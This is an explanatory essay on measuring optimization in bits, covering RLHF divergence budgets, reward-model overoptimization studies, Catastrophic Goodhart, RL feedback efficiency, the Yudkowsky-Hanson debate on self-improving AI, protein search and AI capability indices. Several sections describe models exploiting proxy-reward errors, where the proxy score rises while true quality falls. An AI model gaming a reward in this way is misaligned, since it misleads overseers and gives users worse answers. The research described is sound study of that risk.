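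In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. The language model then learns to maximize

$$E[\text{reward}] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the trained one and $\beta$ is the price of each nat. Developers charge this price because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and they trust it less on answers unlike those it learned from. Some adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a chosen figure, which makes it a budget.

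If the original model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a KL divergence of $K$ nats from that model can raise the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so doubling the maximum gain takes four times the divergence. Best-of-16 sampling diverges by 1.835 nats, which limits its gain to 1.92 standard deviations, and it achieves 1.77.

This limit assumes that the reward measures what we want. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* emphasizes that when the reward is a proxy, the results of best-of-n selection depend critically on the proxy's quality.

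### Overoptimization

The standard curves of true quality against KL divergence come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called them "gold". They used 90,000 of the 100,000 pairs of answers it labeled to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized the answers of GPT-3 models against the proxies and recorded how the gold score changed.

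The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each setup (this $\beta$ is not the price of a nat). According to the first formula, best-of-n selection loses its entire gain at four times the divergence where the gold score peaks. For reinforcement learning, the second formula puts that point at about 7.4 times the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ for both methods, so the harm set in later.

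The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 answers per question (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats).

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection, both to reach its peak and to go past it. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using the divergence to compare different methods. A model's answers can change in ways that add to the divergence but affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. Bits of divergence are still useful for tracking a single method as it goes further.

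In these experiments, penalizing divergence let the model reach a higher proxy score for the same divergence, but the gold score was no better than if training had stopped early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Some later methods train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't remove the decline in quality.

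Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large the budget should be for a given amount of human feedback. In their model, rewards follow a bell curve and the proxy learns from $M$ comparisons. They prove that the true gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the second term is the smaller one, a larger budget can't raise the limit. Each doubling of the comparisons then adds about one bit to the budget worth spending.

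They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the n that gave the highest gold score in best-of-n sampling, trying up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this test shows steeply diminishing returns on data but doesn't really establish the square root. The results with larger proxies supported the square root somewhat more clearly.

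### When a few thousandths of a bit are enough

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a trained model can go far wrong even with a small KL budget when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

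Suppose the proxy overrates an answer by more than $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for any $x$ above 1. The original model then gives an answer overrated by more than 1,000 once in a billion tries. If a trained model gives such answers once in 100 tries and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy reward rises by about 15, and its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.22 bits. A second trained model could give answers overrated by more than a million once in 10,000 tries, compared with once in 10<sup>18</sup> for the original. Its average proxy reward rises by about 150, and its KL divergence is 0.0045 bits.

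The second model gains ten times the reward with about a fiftieth of the divergence. A model that selected rarer and more extreme errors could push the proxy reward as high as we like while the divergence shrank toward zero. The answers are no better than before, because the gain consists entirely of error. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, 0.0045 bits of divergence could raise their average by at most 0.08.

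The same thing happens if we select answers directly. Suppose we keep only answers whose proxy score passes a threshold, and we steadily raise that threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that when the proxy's errors are independent of true quality, the result depends on the tails of the error distribution. If they are much heavier than those of true quality, the average true quality of the surviving answers eventually falls back to where it started. If they are sufficiently light and true quality has no upper limit, the average rises without limit. A hundred bits of selection could therefore produce excellent answers or answers no better on average than unselected ones.

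Real reward models look safer than this. The researchers examined two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of texts and by searching for texts with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. If a model produced their highest-scoring text 1% of the time, its divergence would be 13.35 nats, or 19.3 bits, and it would gain less than 0.03 points of reward. But they couldn't search every text, and they point out that rewards such as trading profits are known to be heavy-tailed.

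The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, not that training would find them. Light tails can't fully explain safety, because gold scores fell in the 2022 experiments too. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there were probably not independent of true quality, so pursuing high errors led to worse answers.

### Success rates in bits

For tasks with a right answer, the tail measure is easy to compute. If the original model solves a problem once in a million tries, a solution is worth log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. If training raises the success rate to one in two, a solution is worth only 1 bit against the new model, so training has supplied the difference:

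$$\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 18.9 \text{ bits}.$$

Measuring in bits makes it easier to see gains that are too small to notice as percentages. Raising a model's success rate from one in a million to one in a thousand is a gain of about 10 bits, but the model would still seem to fail every time on a benchmark. Users would probably notice a rise from 50% to 99% more, even though it is a gain of just under 1 bit.

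The KL divergence is lower here too, because the model still fails half the time. Raising its success rate from one in a million to one in two takes a divergence of at least 9.0 bits.

### New abilities or more frequent ones?

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more often. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this test to several families of models and training algorithms, on problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when $k$ was small, such as a single try, but the original models solved more when $k$ was large.

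An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model solves each of 100 problems 1% of the time, and the trained one solves 60 of them 80% of the time and the other 40 never. With one try per problem, the original model scores 1% and the trained one 48%, but with 500 tries the original scores 99% and the trained one 60%. Training has supplied 6.3 bits on each of the 60 problems but left the model unable to solve the other 40.

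The 2025 study concludes that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the original model and are limited by it. One reason for caution is that a model given many tries can succeed by luck. Answers in the American mathematics competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 independent random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. The study partly addresses this by also examining the reasoning, and reports that the original models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. It also finds that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, can add new lines of reasoning.

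*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that a curriculum can take a model beyond the original's abilities. Counting in bits suggests why the order of problems could matter. A model that solves a hard problem once in a million tries will rarely earn a reward to learn from. If training on easier problems first raises that rate to one in a thousand, training on the hard problem can then supply the remaining 9 bits.

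The disagreement is largely one of degree when measured in bits. A language model that samples from all its possible next words gives every text a nonzero probability, so any correct solution is already possible and every gain is finite. Sampling also cannot show that the original success rate was zero. When every try fails, we get only a lower limit on the gain. If the original model fails 1,000 times in a row and the trained one succeeds half the time, the gain is at least 7.4 bits, with 95% confidence. It seems reasonable to call an ability new if finding it in the original model would take more tries than anyone could run.

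Another kind of evidence is how much a model has to change during training. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They froze the model's weights and trained only a few added numbers, which fixed random matrices converted into changes throughout the network. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 such numbers, stored in 26 bytes, and to 95% with 120. Supervised training on worked solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

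Twenty-six bytes can hold at most 208 bits, so given the matrices, the change that produced this improvement can be specified in at most 208 bits. That seems too little to contain a new method of doing mathematics, which supports the view that training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. On harder problems, training 196 numbers gave 87% of the average improvement from training the whole model. But the original model already solved most of GSM8K, and Morris and colleagues note that models of this family may have seen similar problems before. The result is therefore little evidence about problems that the original model almost never solves.

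### Bits of feedback per episode

We can also count the bits that go into training. In an episode of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and gets a reward. If the reward only indicates success or failure, it provides at most $H(p)$ bits, where $p$ is the success rate. This limit is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, about 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%, and about 0.00002 bits at one in a million.

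Supervised training provides feedback on every token. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimated that predicting the next token of ordinary text supplies up to 16 bits per token at first and about 3 bits for most of training. Reinforcement learning that supplies at most one bit per episode gives far less. Reasoning models were then producing more than 10,000 tokens per episode, so they got less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks, Ord guessed a million tokens per episode, which would give less than a millionth of a bit per token.

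Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same reasoning to whole training runs. One of its experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million episodes, so its feedback would fit in about 0.7 megabytes. Thinking Machines inferred that reinforcement learning should need few adjustable parameters. In its experiments, training even the smallest standard add-on to the network worked as well as training the whole network.

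These figures are upper limits, as Ord points out, and a model may learn much less. The 13-number experiment made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass. Those 90,000 episodes supplied up to 90,000 bits of feedback, but the 13 numbers it trained fit in 208 bits.

Reinforcement learning can supply more than one bit per episode, because a trainer can give partial credit or reward individual steps. Ord notes that a reward with 32 binary digits could in theory supply 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

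A more serious objection is that the bits aren't equally useful. Most of what a model learns from predicting text, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, has nothing to do with the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author calls speculative, argues that reinforcement learning supplies far fewer bits, but that all of them are about how to succeed at the task. The essay points out that strong gains can appear after as few as ten training steps. It also says that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides feedback on every token.

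Morris and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results. In supervised training, the model has to store a solution's irrelevant details along with its useful structure, because nothing distinguishes the two. In reinforcement learning, the features that matter correlate with the reward across many attempts, and the rest canc out. This fits their finding that supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well, though that comparison involved only mathematics. The argument also assumes that the reward measures the intended goal. If the reward is a flawed proxy, some of the bits the model learns from it will fit the proxy's errors.

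Both sides accept that scarce feedback limits reinforcement learning. Ord suggests that reinforcement learning improves the skills it targets but spreads less to other skills than text prediction does. The 2026 essay agrees that reinforcement learning can't teach a language from scratch, and argues that it works only when the required behavior is relatively few bits away from the original model. Developers therefore first train the model on examples similar to the target tasks, so that it succeeds often enough to learn from its rewards. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes a similar remedy for training a very small set of parameters. It first trains a teacher model with no limit on size, then trains the small student on the teacher's feedback on every token.

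The bits of feedback a model receives don't limit its bits of improvement, because feedback on one problem can also improve performance on others. For a single problem, the two can be about equal. A million attempts at a problem with a one-in-a-million success rate supply at most 21 bits of feedback in total, and raising that rate to one in two is a gain of 19 bits. But suppose a model knows the answers to 10,000 problems and puts them in the required format only once in 1,000 tries. A few rewarded attempts could teach it the format and raise its success rate on every problem by almost 10 bits, a total of nearly 100,000. As with Wentworth's password, a little information can make a lot of existing information usable.

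## Whether evolution, humans and AI can be put on one scale

In June 2008, a few months before publishing a formula for optimization power, Yudkowsky used the idea to describe the history of life as a succession of increasingly powerful optimizers. Natural selection came first, then human minds, and self-improving AI would be next. Hanson disputed this account, and MIRI later published their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). If the succession is real, we might hope to put all three optimizers on one scale.

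### Yudkowsky's argument

Before life began, some things formed more often than others, but nothing searched for better designs. Yudkowsky imagines a first replicator that had a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of forming and made ten billion copies. Someone examining things at random would then be ten billion times as likely to find one, which is a gain of 33 bits. But copying errors mattered more, because some faulty copies replicated better and spread in turn.

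Natural selection searches slowly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky calculates that a mutation with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a sexual population of 100,000. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. Brains existed long before people did, but what a cat learns is lost when it dies, while human discoveries accumulate and cover a vast range of problems.

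The most important difference in the argument is what each optimizer can change. Natural selection improves organisms, but organisms have rarely improved natural selection, with sex as the main exception. People improve their tools and sciences, but they haven't redesigned the human brain. Yudkowsky argues that in both cases the optimizer itself stays nearly constant, and progress speeds up mainly because one discovery opens the way to others. An AI that could rewrite its own code would also be improving the optimizer. If it were too weak to do this well, not much would happen, but above some threshold its abilities would grow extremely fast.

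Improvements might get harder to find. In a random search, each additional bit takes twice as many tries, so an AI that doubled its computing power might gain only one bit. Yudkowsky argues that human evolution shows no sign of such steeply diminishing returns. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and brain size grew at a steady or slightly rising rate. He acknowledges that selection for intelligence may have intensified over that period, in which case equal times wouldn't mean equal amounts of selection.

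### Hanson's objections and Bostrom's formula

Hanson interpreted this as a theory that the biggest jumps in growth come from new kinds of optimizers, the next biggest from changes to how an optimizer works, such as sex or writing, and the smallest from ordinary inventions. He checked it against history, starting with a list of five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells to the first animals. He thought perhaps two were changes to how evolution works and none was a new kind of optimizer. More recently, growth sped up with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. These three increases seem similar in size, although only the first involved a new kind of mind. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

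Hanson also argued that an AI able to change its own design might lack the wisdom to change it usefully. He preferred to rely on concepts from the study of economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades, rather than on a new theory of optimization.

Yudkowsky replied that growth rates are a poor guide to optimization. A new type of wolf that hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy would replace the old type, yet the land might support fewer wolves. He also denied that ordinary innovations must have small effects. He claimed that history so far shows what happens when optimizers hardly improve themselves, so it offers little evidence about one that does improve itself. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky couldn't be very confident in concepts that he couldn't connect to any data. This seems to me Hanson's strongest objection for anyone who wants a measurement, since the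 two men couldn't agree on what observation would show that optimization had sped up.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put a related idea into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

Bostrom uses "optimization power" to mean the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If a system supplies effort in proportion to its own intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. Bostrom's optimization power is therefore an input, whereas the tail measure describes a result, so the first can be high while the second is low if a lot of effort achieves little.

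None of the three gives a figure in bits for evolution, humanity or AI as a whole. The replicator example comes closest, but it is invented and covers only the copying. Yudkowsky concedes that the narrowness of the target an optimizer hits "does not correspond very directly to most historical observables", and suggests reasoning about quantities that are easier to observe.

### One protein, 160,000 possibilities

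We can test the idea of a common scale on a problem that different optimizers have tried to solve. GB1, a chain of 56 amino acids, is a part of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016) varied four of its positions. Each can hold any of 20 amino acids, so there are 20<sup>4</sup> = 160,000 variants. They measured the "fitness" of 149,361 variants, meaning how well each folds and binds, and estimated the rest with a statistical model. The natural version, or wild type, has a fitness of 1 by definition, and the best variant has 8.76.

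Finding the best of 160,000 variants counts as log₂ 160,000 = 17.3 bits, or 17.2 if we count only the measured variants, regardless of who or what finds it. The wild type is in the top 2.4%, which is 5.4 bits. We can convert some other results using cut-offs from *ODBO* (2022), a study of search methods. A fitness of 0.31 marks the top 5% of variants, or 4.3 bits, and 2.15 marks the top 1%, or 6.6 bits.

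Wu, Kan and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning-Assisted Directed Protein Evolution with Combinatorial Libraries*, used these data to compare three versions of directed evolution, in which a laboratory makes variants of a protein, tests them and builds on the best. One method tries every change to a single amino acid, keeps the best and repeats this for the remaining positions. Another tests variants at random and recombines the amino acids found in the top three. The last tests 470 random variants, trains neural networks to predict fitness, and then tests the 100 variants with the highest predictions. Each method was limited to about 570 variants.

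| Method | Runs that found the best variant | Average fitness reached | Bits gained over random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.38% | not reported | 0 |
| Recombination | 4.0% | 5.93 | 3.4 |
| Single changes | 4.9% | 5.41 | 3.7 |
| Machine learning | 8.2% | 6.42 | 4.4 |

The last column compares each success rate with the chance of finding the best variant in 570 random tests. Most of the progress, 9.2 bits, comes from testing 570 variants instead of one, and machine learning adds 4.4 bits. The other 3.6 bits remain because machine learning still fails in most runs. It beats single changes by only about 0.7 bits.

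The order of the other two methods depends on the measure. Recombination finds the best variant less often than single changes do, but it reaches a higher average fitness because it is less likely to get stuck at a very poor variant. To put the averages in bits, we need to know how rare each level of fitness is. *How far can you go?*, a review of protein landscapes, reports that the number of variants falls roughly exponentially as fitness rises above the wild type's. If the exponential rate is constant between fitness values of 2.15 and 8.76, the averages correspond to about 11.9 bits for single changes, 12.7 for recombination and 13.5 for machine learning. The best of 570 random variants would average about 10 bits.

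The number of tests a search needs also depends on laboratory technology. Trying every single change takes only 19 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 190 different variants. The budget is three times that, 570 tests, because the usual way of making variants produces a random mixture, so a laboratory has to test many duplicates to see nearly all of them. A laboratory that could order exact DNA sequences would need only 190 tests. The method would then gain 5.3 bits over 190 random tests, more than machine learning gained with 570 tests.

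Later methods do better. The best algorithm in *ODBO* narrows the options before searching, and it found the top variant in all ten runs, while random selection reached an average fitness of 2.71. In *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025) retrained their models after each of several rounds, using 480 variants in total, and generally beat the average simulated run of single changes. But any method that always finds the best variant gets the maximum score of 17.3 bits, so we can compare such methods only by the resources they use. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) found only limited gains from using language models to guide the search on GB1, and attributed this partly to an already strong baseline.

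Yang and colleagues also ran a laboratory campaign on an enzyme with five variable positions, which allow 3.2 million variants. After testing 216 random variants and two sets of 90 predictions, they raised the yield of the desired product from 12% to 93%. Nobody has measured the other variants, so we can't say how many bits of optimization this represents. None of the random variants did as well, which gives a lower limit of about 6 bits with 95% confidence.

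### Natural selection and language models on the same protein

Natural selection can climb this landscape too. Wu, Dai and colleagues found 30 peaks, variants that no single mutation would improve. In their simulation of a large population in which the best available mutation always takes over, 99% of starting points led to one of the 15 peaks fitter than the wild type. Evolution often got around obstacles indirectly, for example by gaining a mutation and losing it later.

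The simulations don't count how many organisms natural selection would need. Suppose the best variant is four mutations away, and each mutation gives its carriers a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000. At 768 generations per mutation, natural selection would need about 3,000 generations and 300 million organisms to reach 17.3 bits. The machine-learning method finds the best variant in only about one run in 12, so a laboratory would have to repeat it, using about 7,000 tests on average, to get the same result. But the comparison is unfair to natural selection, which would be improving many other genes in the same organisms at the same time. A protein's performance in a test tube also isn't the same as an organism's reproductive success.

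The real wild type illustrates this second problem. Its score of 5.4 bits doesn't necessarily mean that natural selection is a weaker optimizer than a simple laboratory procedure. *How far can you go?* reports that the 15 best variants share no amino acid with the wild type at any of the four positions. Perhaps evolution couldn't reach them, or perhaps tighter binding wouldn't have helped the bacteria. In the second case, the wild type's score is weak evidence of how strong selection was.

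Language models have also been tested on the problem. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gave five models 60 measurements each on GB1, with the amino acids renamed so that the models couldn't answer from memory. The measurements were noisy, so the models had to decide when to repeat one. The variant GPT-6.1 Sol chose had an average fitness of 6.36, compared with 4.90 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.78 for Opus 4.7. DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 0.84, slightly below the wild type, because it used 96% of its measurements on variants it had already measured. A simple scripted rule averaged 6.09, and Karim and Keon regard GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over it as uncertain.

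GPT-6.1 Sol's score is not directly comparable with that of the 2019 machine-learning method, although it appears to match it with about a tenth of the measurements. The simulation rejected any order for a variant outside the top 7% without counting it as a measurement, so each rejection gave the model some uncounted information. Each model also started from a variant in the top 3.5%, which is already worth 4.8 bits. Even when the protein and the goal are the same, two scores are comparable only if the starting points are the same and information is counted in the same way.

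### Chess

In chess, people and machines play by the same rules for the same goal. The standard scale is the Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player is $d$ points ahead, the odds in their favor are $10^{d/400}$ to 1, counting a draw as half a win. The odds double with about every 120 points, so we can express a rating difference in bits.

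Yudkowsky rates Deep Blue at about 2,700 points, using 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3,202 on an ordinary desktop processor that performed about 2.4 billion. The 502-point gap gives Deep Rybka odds of about 18 to 1 over Deep Blue, or 4.2 bits, with a fifth of the computing speed. Kasparov's highest rating was 2,851, which is 351 points, or 2.9 bits, below Deep Rybka's. The comparison with Kasparov is approximate because Deep Rybka earned its rating against other programs and he earned his against people.

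These bits measure the odds against an opponent, while the tail measure would compare a player with chance. Suppose someone beats Kasparov in 40 moves, with about 30 legal options each time. If only one sequence of moves could win, the victory would amount to 40 × log₂ 30, or 196 bits. The true figure is lower because many sequences win, and nobody knows how many, but it would be the same for every player who beats him. A player who wins 95% of their games against Kasparov scores less than one bit more than a player who wins half. A scale that starts from random play hardly separates strong players, which is probably why chess players use one that compares them with each other.

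Efficiency on any one task is weak evidence of which optimizer is more efficient in general. Yudkowsky estimates that Kasparov examined perhaps two moves per second, and he still played competitively against a machine that examined vastly more. But Kasparov's brain evolved for purposes other than chess, and a pocket calculator beats it at multiplication.

### What goes wrong across tasks

When optimizers work on different problems, the number of bits depends heavily on how large each problem is. If all 56 positions in GB1 could vary, finding the single best sequence would be worth 242 bits instead of 17.3. A bacterium's whole genome is worth 10 million bits against random DNA, while a win at chess is worth at most a few hundred. That difference doesn't show that natural selection is tens of thousands of times as powerful as a chess champion.

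Time spans differ just as much. An asexual population in which half the offspring survive gains at most one bit per generation, while choosing the best of 16 answers from a language model supplies several bits in seconds. But natural selection has worked on millions of species at once for billions of years. The comparison therefore depends on whether we measure bits per second, which favors fast hardware, or total bits, which favors the process that has run longest.

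Every optimizer after the first also builds on earlier work. A protein engineer who starts from the wild type already has 5.4 of the 17.2 bits. The engineer also relies on people who discovered DNA, built sequencing machines and decided which four positions were worth varying. Comparing AI with one engineer, a laboratory or the whole economy would therefore give different answers. Even for the whole economy, Yudkowsky argues that adding up the computing power of every human brain greatly overstates what an AI would have to match, because most people aren't scientists, scientists spend much of their time on other things, and everyone has to learn what others already know.

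Adding up the bits credited to different optimizers can count the same bits twice. Suppose engineers start from the wild type and find the best variant. Reaching the wild type is worth 5.4 bits, and picking the best of the variants that are at least as good is worth another 11.8. These add up to 17.2 bits because the second step starts where the first one ended. But suppose we instead credit each optimizer with the bits that would be lost without it. Without the engineers, the protein would have stayed at 5.4 bits, so they get credit for 11.8. Without evolution, there would have been no protein and no engineers, so evolution gets credit for all 17.2. The credits add up to 29 bits for a 17.2-bit result. If an AI found the variant, evolution would again get full credit because it produced the brains that built the AI, and the AI's developers would get full credit too.

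Most of these problems don't affect Yudkowsky's argument, because it depends on whether an optimizer can improve itself, not on its total in bits. But we can't use bits to confirm that evolution, humans and AI form a series of rising power. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence formula would avoid some of the difficulties by testing every agent in the same environments, but its rankings depend on how we weight those environments.

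### The scales that researchers use for AI

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI evaluation research is full of results that nobody can properly compare, partly because researchers rarely establish what kind of scale they are using. On some scales only the order of the numbers is meaningful, while on others the differences or ratios are too. Two well-known attempts to compare AI systems across many tasks do not use bits.

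One measure is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation organization METR. METR records how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

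Increasing the horizon from one hour to 27 is 4.8 doublings, but these aren't bits of optimization, because a task that takes a person twice as long isn't necessarily half as likely to be solved by chance. The horizon has familiar units and a natural zero, so it makes sense to call one horizon twice as long as another. However, it can only be measured with tasks that people can finish. Nobody knows how long a person would need to design a rabbit, so natural selection's main achievements can't be placed on the scale.

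The other is the research organization Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses other AI models as its reference. It uses results from many benchmarks to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI introduced the index in 2025 and fixed its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, it reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high. Later that month, it found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied this record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

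Like a utility function, Epoch AI's index has an arbitrary zero point and unit, so 174 points isn't 16% more capability than 150. Differences are more meaningful. The 24 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 are slightly more than the 20 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. To turn the index into bits, Epoch AI would need a baseline probability of success for every question in every benchmark, and the total would depend on the number of questions. People could be placed on the index if they took enough of the same tests, but the tests can't be applied to natural selection.
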